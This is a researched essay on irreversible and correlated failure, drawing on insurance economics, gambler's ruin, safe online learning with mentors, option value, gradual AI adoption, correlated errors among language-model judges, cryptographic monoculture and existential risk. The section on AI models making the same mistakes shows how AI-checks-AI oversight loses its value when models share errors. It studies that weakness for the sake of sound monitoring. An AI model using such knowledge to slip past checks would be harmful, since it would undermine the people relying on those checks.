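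Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 whose activity has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the owner expects to pay only $1,000. Suppose the risk is 1% per year and a safety device costing $2,000 a year would halve it. The device would prevent $5,000 of expected harm a year but save the owner only $500, so an owner who cares only about money will not buy it.

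If customers choose on price, competition can remove the careful firms first, much as long dry spells removed the birds that nested above flood height. The device raises a careful firm's costs every year, while each careless firm has about a 90% chance of going ten years without an accident.

Owners in this position also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured the full $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Shavell therefore examines laws that require insurance. In the example with the $1 million harm, $500,000 of coverage would cost $5,000 a year at a fair price. If the insurer can check for the safety device, installing it cuts the premium by $2,500, more than the device costs.

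If the insurer cannot observe how careful owners are, compulsory insurance can give them even less reason to be careful, because the premium stays the same whatever they do and the insurer pays for much of the damage. A minimum asset requirement may then work better. It bars firms that own too little to be worth suing, and it leaves the remaining owners' money at stake. But it also shuts out some small firms whose work is worth more than the harm they are likely to cause. Compulsory insurance can do the same to firms that cannot afford the premium. For this reason, Shavell finds that the best asset requirement is always lower than the full possible harm, and that the best insurance requirement may be too.

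Other remedies include making a firm's business partners liable for the harm it does, forbidding liability insurance where it would encourage carelessness, and regulating safety directly. Insurance raises the limit on what victims can recover, but a large enough accident can bankrupt the insurer too. Direct regulation does not depend on anyone's ability to pay after an accident, but the regulator has to know which precautions are worth taking and be able to check that firms take them.

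## Irreversible failure: why trial and error breaks down when a mistake cannot be undone

A bankrupt firm's workers and machines can go to other firms, but a gambler who has lost everything cannot place another bet, and for a species the equivalent loss is extinction.

Suppose a bettor stakes everything in every round on a bet that doubles the stake with probability 99% and loses it with probability 1%. Each round multiplies expected wealth by 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, so a bettor who starts with one dollar has an expected wealth of about 5 × 10²⁹ dollars after 100 rounds. But ruin is more likely than not by round 69. The probability of having any money left is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, after 100 rounds and about 0.7% after 500.

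Expected wealth keeps rising because it averages over all possible outcomes, including the rare ones in which the bettor survives and wins an enormous amount. A thousand independent bettors who pooled their winnings would do very well, since about 366 of them would still be playing after 100 rounds. Elimination worked for the thousand separate workshops for a similar reason. A single bettor has only one sequence of rounds, which ends at the first loss.

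Lowering the risk to 0.1% per round only makes ruin take about ten times as long. For a lasting chance of survival, the risk has to keep falling. If it falls by a tenth every round, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, the risks add up to 10%, and the bettor has about a 90% chance of never being ruined. Learning how to lower the risk is difficult because the one result that would reveal the error also ends the game.

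### Geometric mean growth

Wealth that goes through many rounds is multiplied by one growth factor after another, so an ordinary average of the factors is misleading. If the factor is *l*₁ with probability *p*₁ and *l*₂ with probability *p*₂, the arithmetic mean *E* and the geometric mean *G* are

*E* = *p*₁*l*₁ + *p*₂*l*₂

ln *G* = *p*₁ ln *l*₁ + *p*₂ ln *l*₂

Over a long run, wealth typically grows by a factor of about *G* per round. For the bettor who stakes everything, *E* is 1.98 but *G* is zero, because a single factor of zero makes the whole product zero. If the bettor holds back 2% of the money each round, *E* falls slightly to 1.96 and *G* rises to 1.89. A loss still costs 98% of the bettor's wealth, but the remaining 2% can be used to keep betting.

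Biologists use the geometric mean to explain bet-hedging. Some desert plants, for example, leave part of their seed dormant each year in case every seedling dies. Many biologists have also treated the geometric mean as a guide to long-term survival. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, tested this with simulated populations of 100 individuals. Each individual had a whole number of offspring, so that a population could reach zero.

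One study compared three populations whose growth factor took one of two values with equal probability: 0.8 or 0.75, 1.0 or 0.6, and 1.2 or 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.775 in all three. After about 15 generations, the third population was the most likely to survive, although its conditions varied the most. All three were shrinking, but a run of good years could keep the third going for longer. Even with a slightly higher geometric mean, the steadiest population could still have the lowest chance of survival.

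The best strategy can also depend on how long the population has to last. In another comparison, a generalist with the highest geometric mean survived best for the first 30 generations, but a specialist was ahead after 40. The difference was so small that Okabe and colleagues needed a million runs to confirm it. These reversals occurred in populations headed for extinction anyway. When the researchers held the arithmetic mean constant, more variation made survival less likely, as the usual theory predicts. The geometric mean remains a useful guide to growth, but estimating survival also requires the starting size, the variability and the time span.

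### Heaven or Hell

Computer scientists study trial and error as a mathematical problem called online learning, in which a learner must perform well while still learning. In each round, it observes a situation and chooses an action. Its regret is how much less reward it earns than some reference strategy would have earned. A typical theorem guarantees that average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

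Such a guarantee allows for serious mistakes as long as later rounds can make up for them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways theorists ensure this. Some return the learner to its starting point at intervals, and some assume it can get from any state to any other. Others compare it only with the best strategy available from its present position, so a learner that has already ruined its prospects counts as a success if it then does as well as it can.

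The "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why theorists need some assumption of this sort. A learner must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. No method can do better than a coin toss. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per round, a learner that chooses wrongly loses almost one unit for every round that remains. If it could go back, it would try both actions and keep the better one, with only a single bad round.

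*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a general form of the dilemma. In an unrestricted environment, a learner must try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it, to be sure of eventually finding the best strategy, but if it judges exploration too dangerous, it may never find that strategy.

### Learning by asking for help

One way to avoid irreversible mistakes is to learn from somebody who already knows which actions are safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. If *μ*ₜ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in round *t*, the chance of getting through *T* rounds is the product *μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*_T, as it was for the bettor. The learner never observes these probabilities. It should end up almost as safe as the mentor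 while asking for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

The learner can apply the mentor's answer to similar situations. If the mentor's action is safe in one situation, using it in another adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a constant. This property is called local generalization. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also applies to a 3.1 mm spot.

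Even with a perfectly safe mentor, a learner that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe if there are enough rounds. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the learner can't use an answer about one section to work out which action is safe in another.

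Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and *L* is 1. The wrong action has an average risk of only 1 in 40,000 of causing catastrophe. A learner that asks 1,000 questions knows the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the others, where it is wrong half the time. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for all million rounds is about 1 in 77,000. Ten thousand questions would be enough to learn every section, but in the proof, the number of sections can grow faster than the number of questions.

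Limited help is enough if the mentor's strategy belongs to a known class simple enough that it could be learned if mistakes were harmless. Rules such as "brake if an obstacle is closer than *x* meters" form a simple class because only *x* is unknown. The technical condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension when situations do not cluster too tightly. Both dimensions measure how freely a class's strategies can fit arbitrary patterns of answers, and this freedom grows without limit in the proof of the impossibility theorem.

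The learner in the positive result keeps mistakes rare by giving less weight to candidate strategies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It keeps each mistake small by asking for help whenever its chosen action does not match an answer the mentor gave in a similar enough situation. As the number of rounds grows, the learner's total extra risk of catastrophe and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero.

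That share can fall very slowly. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the share shrinks like *T*^(−1/(4*n* + 2)), where *T* is the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound after a million rounds is 10% when *n* is 1, but 72% when *n* is 10. A learner in a complicated environment may need almost constant supervision for a very long time.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to learners that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. It compares the learner with a mentor who starts from the same place and acts independently, so a learner in Hell gets no credit for doing as well as possible there. Under similar assumptions, average regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question both approach zero. The learner must fully observe its situation and perfectly measure how similar two situations are. The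 second requirement amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The mentor need not be ideal, but the theorem guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as the mentor.

Ebtekar and Cohen use pessimism to decide when a learner should defer to a mentor. The learner receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a huge loss. Suppose its expected reward is 0.9 if it carries on as usual, while a new scheme would yield either a reward of 1 or a loss of 1,000. The learner rejects the scheme if it estimates the chance of that loss at more than about 1 in 10,000. It hands control to the mentor when its expected reward falls below a threshold. It also does so at random, less and less often, so that the mentor can explore.

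They proved that this learner eventually matches or beats its best mentor in almost all rounds, and that its own reward-seeking never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. Both results assume that the learner considers the true environment possible, and no computer can run this idealized learner exactly. Safety also depends on the mentors, who do the exploring and could cause the disaster themselves.

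### Learning when to do nothing

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with an option to abstain, which always earns zero. If the learner acts, it can gain at most 1 but may lose any amount. The learner knows that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation, and that the reward for acting changes by at most *L* for each unit of distance from that situation.

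Two theorems show why the learner must be cautious and when caution fails. If very distant situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is far away, no method can guarantee that average regret approaches zero, because acting even once could be disastrous and abstaining forever could forfeit a reward in every round.

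Between these extremes, the learner can experiment close to what it knows. The paper's algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar situation at a distance of ln *T*, about 14 units for a million rounds, and abstains beyond it. Inside the boundary, it divides situations into small cells and acts in each cell until the results show acting there is harmful. It still learns from its own mistakes, but the boundary limits how bad each one can be. Average regret approaches zero if the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the learner knows *L* and how noisy the rewards are.

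This result covers a weaker kind of irreversibility than Heaven or Hell. Any particular loss, however large, becomes negligible if the learner continues for long enough, and the learner can leave every state in the model. The result also requires an action that is always safe. A delivery robot can usually stop and wait, but a surgical robot halfway through an operation may harm the patient by doing nothing.

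### The value of waiting

Economists have studied when to postpone an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that keeping a choice open can be valuable in itself if better information is expected later. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods and a piece of land that an owner can preserve or develop.

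Suppose a government is deciding whether to dam a valley. The dam would bring benefits worth $40 million in the first period, after construction costs, and $50 million in the second. Leaving the valley alone is worth $30 million in the first period. There is a 30% chance that the valley's plants turn out to be medically useful, in which case leaving it alone will be worth $120 million in the second period. Otherwise it will be worth $10 million. Biologists will know whether the plants are useful before the second period begins.

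| Choice | First period | Second period (expected) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Preserve permanently | 30 | 43 | 73 |
| Wait, then decide | 30 | 71 | 101 |

A government that compares only the first two choices will build now. If it waits, it can preserve the valley when the plants are useful and build the dam when they are not, which gives 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 50 = $71 million in the second period. Without new information, the best it could do in that period would be to build, for $50 million. The difference of $21 million is the option value as Fisher defines it:

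option value = E[max(preserve, build)] − max(E[preserve], E[build])

OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines it as the gain from waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments, which is $11 million here. By either definition, the value depends on learning and irreversibility, not on a dislike of risk, since the example compares only expected amounts. If no information arrived, waiting would be worth $80 million, and building now would be better. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley for free, building now and reconsidering later would be worth $111 million, more than waiting.

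There is little evidence on how large the effect is in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but the effect mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

### Adopting a risky technology gradually

A society can adopt a new technology gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Their main example of the new technology is generative AI. It may turn out to have disastrous uses, and if it does, some of the sectors already using it will not be able to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so more sectors can safely adopt the new technology.

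Let *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ be the output a sector would get from the new and old technologies, which grow at rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt it when

*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is the immediate gain. On the right, *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector, which is the old technology's future output plus damage of *δ* times the new technology's output, minus the new technology's output. The discount rate *ρ* converts future amounts into present ones.

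In their numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology would be stuck. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60.

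Faster growth delays full adoption because the damage grows along with the technology. In the formula, *ρ* − *g*ₙ shrinks as growth speeds up, which makes the possible loss larger. Faster growth also makes the technology attractive sooner. The formula implies that the first sectors should adopt after about 9 years in the fast case and 18 in the slow one, but that the most dangerous sectors should wait longer in the fast case. When damage is smaller than the technology's own output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

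Private firms in this model adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, much as Shavell's underinsured owners took too little care. A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government can set a separate rate for each sector. Otherwise, the government can still help by barring the most dangerous sectors from using it until a set date.

These timetables depend on the model's assumption that the danger becomes clear at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. If people could discover the danger only through use, they would learn nothing during a complete delay, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that trying the technology in a few sectors might then be worthwhile. In their model, society also survives the disaster, and some sectors can return to the old technology.

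### When delay is irreversible too

Waiting can also do permanent harm, and the OECD chapter gives global warming as an example. Postponing emission cuts avoids spending money that nobody could recover if warming proved less harmful than expected. But the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and some of the resulting damage is irreversible too. People who consider only the risk of acting too soon will therefore choose delay too often.

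The model of gradual adoption leaves out some of the losses from delay. It includes the output a sector forgoes by waiting, but in the model the new technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. If improvement depended on use, delay would also slow later progress. And if the technology would have saved lives, later growth could not bring back the people who died in the meantime.

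Suppose the dam in the valley example would also prevent floods, and that without it there is a 10% chance of a flood in the first period that would do $150 million of permanent damage. The expected loss is $15 million, so waiting is now worth $86 million and building immediately is better. With a 5% chance, waiting would still be better, at $93.5 million. The two choices are equal at about 7%, so a modest error in estimating the risk could reverse the decision. According to the OECD chapter, the probabilities for catastrophic warming may not be known at all.

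## Correlated failure: when everything fails at once

The dam decision concerned a single valley. When there are many valleys, firms or lineages, it also matters whether they fail separately or together, and the average failure rate can be the same either way.

If 100 firms each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year, the expected number of failures is five, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the firms fail independently, between one and ten will fail in about 98% of years, and the chance that all 100 fail is around 1 in 10¹³⁰. If instead a single shared shock causes every failure, as with the workshops' shared boiler, no firms fail in 19 years out of 20, on average, and all 100 fail in the other.

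Most real cases lie in between. Suppose a shared shock has a 1% chance of destroying every firm, and each firm also has about a 4% chance of failing for reasons of its own. The total risk to each is still 5%. In an ordinary year about four in 100 firms fail and others copy the survivors, so elimination appears to be working. But the survivors are also vulnerable to the shared shock, so copying them doesn't remove that weakness.

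Statisticians measure this dependence with the correlation *ρ*, which is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when units always fail together. The share of *n* units that fail varies as much as it would among a smaller number of independent units, *n*ₑ:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

In the mixed example *ρ* is about 0.19, so the 100 firms are equivalent to five independent ones. A thousand such firms would be equivalent to 5.2.

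### Good and bad years for a whole lineage

The population geneticist John Gillespie worked out in the 1970s what this difference means for evolution. Overton and Sharkey (2021), in *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations*, describe his distinction between variation within a generation, as when predators find some nests and miss others, and variation between generations, when all individuals face the same conditions at once. Let *μ* be the average number of offspring per individual, *σ*² the variance of that number, and *G* again the geometric mean growth factor. If the variation is small, then approximately

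ln *G* ≈ ln *μ* − *σ*² / (2*μ*²*n*ₑ)

When individuals have independent luck, *n*ₑ is the size of the lineage and the last term is nearly zero. When a whole generation shares the same luck, *n*ₑ is 1, and the lineage's growth rate falls by about half the variance if *μ* is close to 1. It falls because growth factors multiply, as the bettor's did.

For example, suppose a lineage starts with 1,000 individuals, who leave an average of 1.35 offspring each in good conditions and 0.75 in bad ones, with both equally likely. Then *μ* is 1.05 and *σ*² is 0.09. If each individual faces good or bad conditions independently, the lineage grows by almost exactly 5% per generation and is about 130 times as large after 100 generations. If all individuals face the same conditions in each generation, the formula gives growth of 0.8% per generation, close to the exact figure of 0.6%, and the lineage typically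 does not double in 100 generations.

Bet-hedging, which gives up some average success for safety in bad years, is the evolved response to luck that affects all individuals at once. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes it from insurance, which improves an individual's own expected success. For example, a small bird that stores extra fat for cold nights is insuring itself.

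In conservative bet-hedging, every individual plays safe. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) compares a safe option that always yields 1.8 with a risky one that yields 0.2 or 3.8 with equal probability. If these are numbers of offspring and each individual has its own luck, risk-takers average 2 and outgrow those that play safe. If all risk-takers share the same luck, their lineage's growth factor is √(0.2 × 3.8), or about 0.87, and it shrinks toward extinction. The half-variance formula would give 1.33, which is far too high, because it fails when the swings are this large. Risk-takers also do better if they add up the results of several gambles before breeding. With five gambles, the two options do about equally well.

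In diversified bet-hedging, relatives differ so that the same conditions do not kill them all, as with the desert plants' dormant seeds. Suppose half of all years are good, a germinating seed leaves five seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, and a dormant seed has an 80% chance of surviving to the next year. If every seed germinates, the lineage multiplies by 2.5 a year on average but dies out in the first bad year. If 60% stay dormant, the average falls to 1.48, but the geometric mean is 1.09 and the lineage persists. If conditions varied from place to place instead of from year to year, and the seeds scattered widely, dormancy would only slow the lineage's growth.

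Bad luck can matter even when it strikes individuals independently. Overton and Sharkey found that if individuals compete only with a few neighbors, reducing the variation within a generation can help however large the whole population is, because luck averages out only over those few individuals.

### Banks that diversify in the same way

A bank can protect itself by holding several kinds of loans, but *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) showed that if many banks diversify in the same way, more of them may fail together. An example with two banks shows why. Each kind of loan has a 10% chance of losing 30% of its value in a year and a 2% chance of losing 80%, independently of the other kinds. A bank fails if it loses more than 20% of its assets.

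| What the banks hold | Chance that a given bank fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of loan each, not the same kind | 12% | 1.4% |
| The same two kinds, half and half | 5% | 5% |
| Two kinds each, with none in common | 5% | 0.25% |

A bank that spreads its money over two kinds of loans can absorb a moderate loss on one of them, so its own risk of failure falls by more than half. But when both banks do this, a severe loss on either kind destroys them both. In this example, society does better with specialized banks if losing both does more than six times as much harm as losing one. Beale and colleagues assume that the harm grows disproportionately as more banks fail at once, and they suggest that regulators encourage banks to diversify in different ways, as in the last row of the table.

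Before the crisis of 2007–2009, few people looked at the problem this way. Andrew Haldane and Robert May write in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* that financial institutions developed increasingly elaborate instruments to improve their own returns at seemingly minimal risk, with essentially no attention to the stability of the whole system.

Government rescues give banks a further reason to be alike. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer argue that when one bank fails, the survivors can buy it, but when many fail, too few healthy buyers remain. The regulator then prefers to rescue some or all of the failed banks. This gives the whole industry a soft budget constraint, since bankers know that in a crisis the regulator would break a promise never to rescue them.

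Suppose two banks each have a 10% chance of failing. Owners whose bank fails alone lose everything, but if both banks fail, a rescue leaves each bank's owners with $20 million. With independent loans, both banks fail 1% of the time, so the rescue is worth an average of $0.2 million to each bank's owners. With identical loans, both fail 10% of the time, and it is worth $2 million. The loans are no better, so the extra $1.8 million comes entirely from the public. A bank with independent loans has a 9% chance of surviving when the other fails and buying its assets cheaply, but it would have to make more than $20 million on the purchase to do better than it would with identical loans.

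Acharya and Yorulmazer find that small banks have a stronger incentive to herd than large banks. A plausible reason is that a very large bank can expect a rescue even if it fails alone.

*Let the Worst One Fail* proposes a way to keep some discipline on banks when a government cannot refuse to help. The government supports the banks that performed best and closes or merges the worst, so bankers still compete to avoid the bottom of the ranking. This restores a form of elimination even when many banks are in trouble at once. However, it depends on banks being different from one another. If they all hold the same loans, the ranking may reflect little but luck.

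### AI models that make the same mistakes

People who use one AI model to check another rely on the two making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 language models. In a set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and architectures.

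Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since very different models can pick the same tempting wrong option. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures agreement against a baseline that accounts for how tempting each question's wrong answers are.

Newer models have not become more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. The table gives their results on the same 400 pairs of responses, with *n*ₑ calculated from the formula above.

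| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | *n*ₑ | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten judges from five small open-weight models | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but together they provided less evidence than one and a half independent judges would. Adjusting for each pair's difficulty for the small models hardly changed the correlation among the leading models, so that kind of difficulty does not explain it. Adding weaker models provided more independent information but did not improve on the three leading models alone. The majority vote of those three was barely better than their average member.

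Correlations between pairs of models can also miss the worst case, where all the models are wrong at once. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time. In the first case, either none or exactly two are wrong. In the second, either exactly one or all three are wrong. Each case has four possible patterns of errors, all equally likely. Every pair has a correlation of zero in both cases, but the three models are never all wrong together in the first case and are all wrong a quarter of the time in the second.

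*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and then looks for the effect in 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong (5.2%), while a statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are not many, and an error in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. Still, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those problems right.

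The correlation between models varies widely by task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90 with one another. Coming from different companies is therefore weak evidence that two models are independent, and anyone relying on a second model has to measure the overlap on their own task.

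Shared errors matter most when many institutions act on them. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared error accounts for only part of the gap.

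### Everyone's locks on the same mathematics

Cryptography is deliberately uniform. Two computers must use the same method to exchange secrets, and cryptographers trust a method only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. A few well-studied algorithms are therefore safer than thousands of homemade ones. But a flaw in the mathematics of a widely used algorithm affects every device that uses it, and there is no sound earlier version to restore, as there was after the CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024.

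On December 2, 2026, American security agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so every system built on that mathematics had them from the start, however long it had run without trouble.

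Neither the agencies nor the companies named the algorithms. But the National Security Agency told operators which methods to look for, and Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred from them that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These curves protect a large share of web connections. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard of a break in P-256, one of the most common of these curves, from a source he considers reliable. This is good circumstantial evidence, but there is no public confirmation.

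The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, announced on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organizations to switch faster. Soghoian points out that NIST seems to have been referring to research Anthropic had already published, not to the private discoveries. The assurance about those discoveries comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which say the new standards rest on different mathematics without the same weaknesses.

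Replacing a shared part everywhere takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their systems several years from now and have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Valsorda notes that methods of proving identity are especially slow to fix, because a system stays exposed until it stops trusting the last vulnerable key. Soghoian worries that a rushed change could take down important systems. A new algorithm also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied and stored to decrypt later, so for those secrets the failure would be irreversible as well as correlated.

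NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) discusses how to build systems whose operators can replace a cryptographic algorithm without interrupting their work. Everyone still uses the same algorithm at any given time, but they can recover more easily if it turns out to be flawed.

Another precaution is to combine an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. If each had an independent 5% chance of being broken within some period, the chance of both being broken would be 0.25%. But a single advance, such as AI systems that are much better at mathematics, could threaten both and make the true figure higher. Valsorda reports that the National Security Agency, which used to advise against such hybrids, now accepts them for the sake of speed. The two main replacements, one for exchanging keys and the other for signatures, both rely on lattice mathematics,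 so systems that adopt them without a hybrid will again depend on a single area of mathematics.

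## Failure of a whole civilization

If every cryptographic system that relies on the same mathematics fails at once, cryptographers can still design new ones. A failure that destroys civilization leaves nobody to make repairs and no rival civilization to copy.

Past collapses were failures of single states or settlements, and other societies survived them. The last Roman emperor in the West lost his throne in 476, but the eastern half of the empire lasted almost another thousand years. Its jurists compiled Roman law in the sixth century. Scholars in Bologna began teaching from that compilation in the late eleventh century, and it shaped the law of much of Europe. The Norse settlements in Greenland died out in the fifteenth century, but the Inuit, who lived by hunting seals and whales, survived there.

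### Bostrom's argument against trial and error

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classifies disasters by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. A conventional world war would be global, but humanity could recover from it. A genocide that destroys a people is terminal for them but local. An existential risk is both global and terminal, because it threatens to destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or to limit its potential drastically and permanently.

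People learned to manage poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics because these happened many times and left survivors who could change their habits. Nobody can learn to manage existential disasters this way, because the first one would leave nobody in a position to use the lesson. Bostrom concludes that societies must foresee such threats and pay to prevent them.

He expects societies to find this difficult. Their institutions and fears come from experience with smaller disasters, and whoever reduces an existential risk gets only a small part of the benefit, since everyone shares it. Most of the serious risks he has in mind have no precedent, though he allows that milder versions of a few can teach something. Small meteor impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of a large one.

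### Wildavsky's defense of error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defends trial and error against "trial without error", his name for a policy of allowing a new technology only once somebody has shown that it will do no harm. His argument, which James Short reviews in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), starts from the premises that nobody can be certain what a change will do and that the same things produce both safety and harm, as when a drug saves most patients and injures a few. A society that forbids every trial that might do harm therefore gives up some safety, because it never finds the treatments and machines that would have replaced older, more dangerous ones.

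Wildavsky adds a "rule of sacrifice", under which a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and some of them fail. He therefore opposes government rescues of large firms. He prefers resilience, the ability to recover from errors and learn from them, to anticipation, which tries to prevent them. Anticipation is better only when people can predict a danger and know what to do about it.

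In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within days Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident refuted his theory in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*. The accident fits the theory fairly well, because the damage stayed mostly inside one plant and American operators founded an institute before the end of the year to share the lessons of such failures.

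The rule of sacrifice does not justify a trial that could destroy the whole system, and Wildavsky limited his own claim. He wrote that backup parts make a system safer only if they fail independently of the parts they back up. He wanted people to sample the unknown "in small doses", and he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already accepted in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

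Bostrom and Wildavsky can therefore both be right, because they are discussing different trials. They still disagree about how much to spend on dangers nobody has seen. Wildavsky and Weiner point out that people can imagine a potentially limitless number of evils but meet only a limited number, so a society that prepared for every evil it could imagine could exhaust its resources.

Prevention can make extinction more likely. Suppose civilization has a 0.5% chance of ending this century, and a new technology would halve that risk but has a 0.1% chance of ending civilization itself. Allowing the technology lowers the total risk to about 0.35%, so banning it would be more dangerous. If the technology's own risk were 0.3%, a ban would be safer. Trial and error cannot show in advance which case applies.

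Wildavsky thought that experience supported boldness, since societies had become safer while taking on one new hazard after another. But according to Short, many of these hazards were not new, and scientists had only just discovered them. He also credits part of the improvement to governments that monitored public health, which is a form of anticipation. The safety record also comes from a civilization that still exists, so it could not include a trial that ended that civilization.

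### Three chances to stop a disaster

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defense. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild if it does. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that a catastrophe happens, *g* is the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. If these are 10%, 20% and 5%, *p* is 0.1%. Halving any one of them halves *p*, so the next dollar should go to whichever is cheapest to halve. But taking one percentage point off *c* lowers *p* by a tenth, while taking one point off *e* lowers it by a fifth.

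The strength of each layer depends on the disaster, as three of their examples illustrate.

| Disaster | Prevention | Response | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid whose dust stops crops from growing | Find and deflect it | Almost none, because the damage is global at once | Secure food supplies |
| Engineered virus that terrorists release | Combat extremism, restrict dangerous information | Detect the outbreak while it is small | Isolated, self-sufficient communities |
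| Nuclear war after a false alarm | Fail-safe warning systems | Few chances, because the damage grows in very few steps | Self-sufficient shelters |

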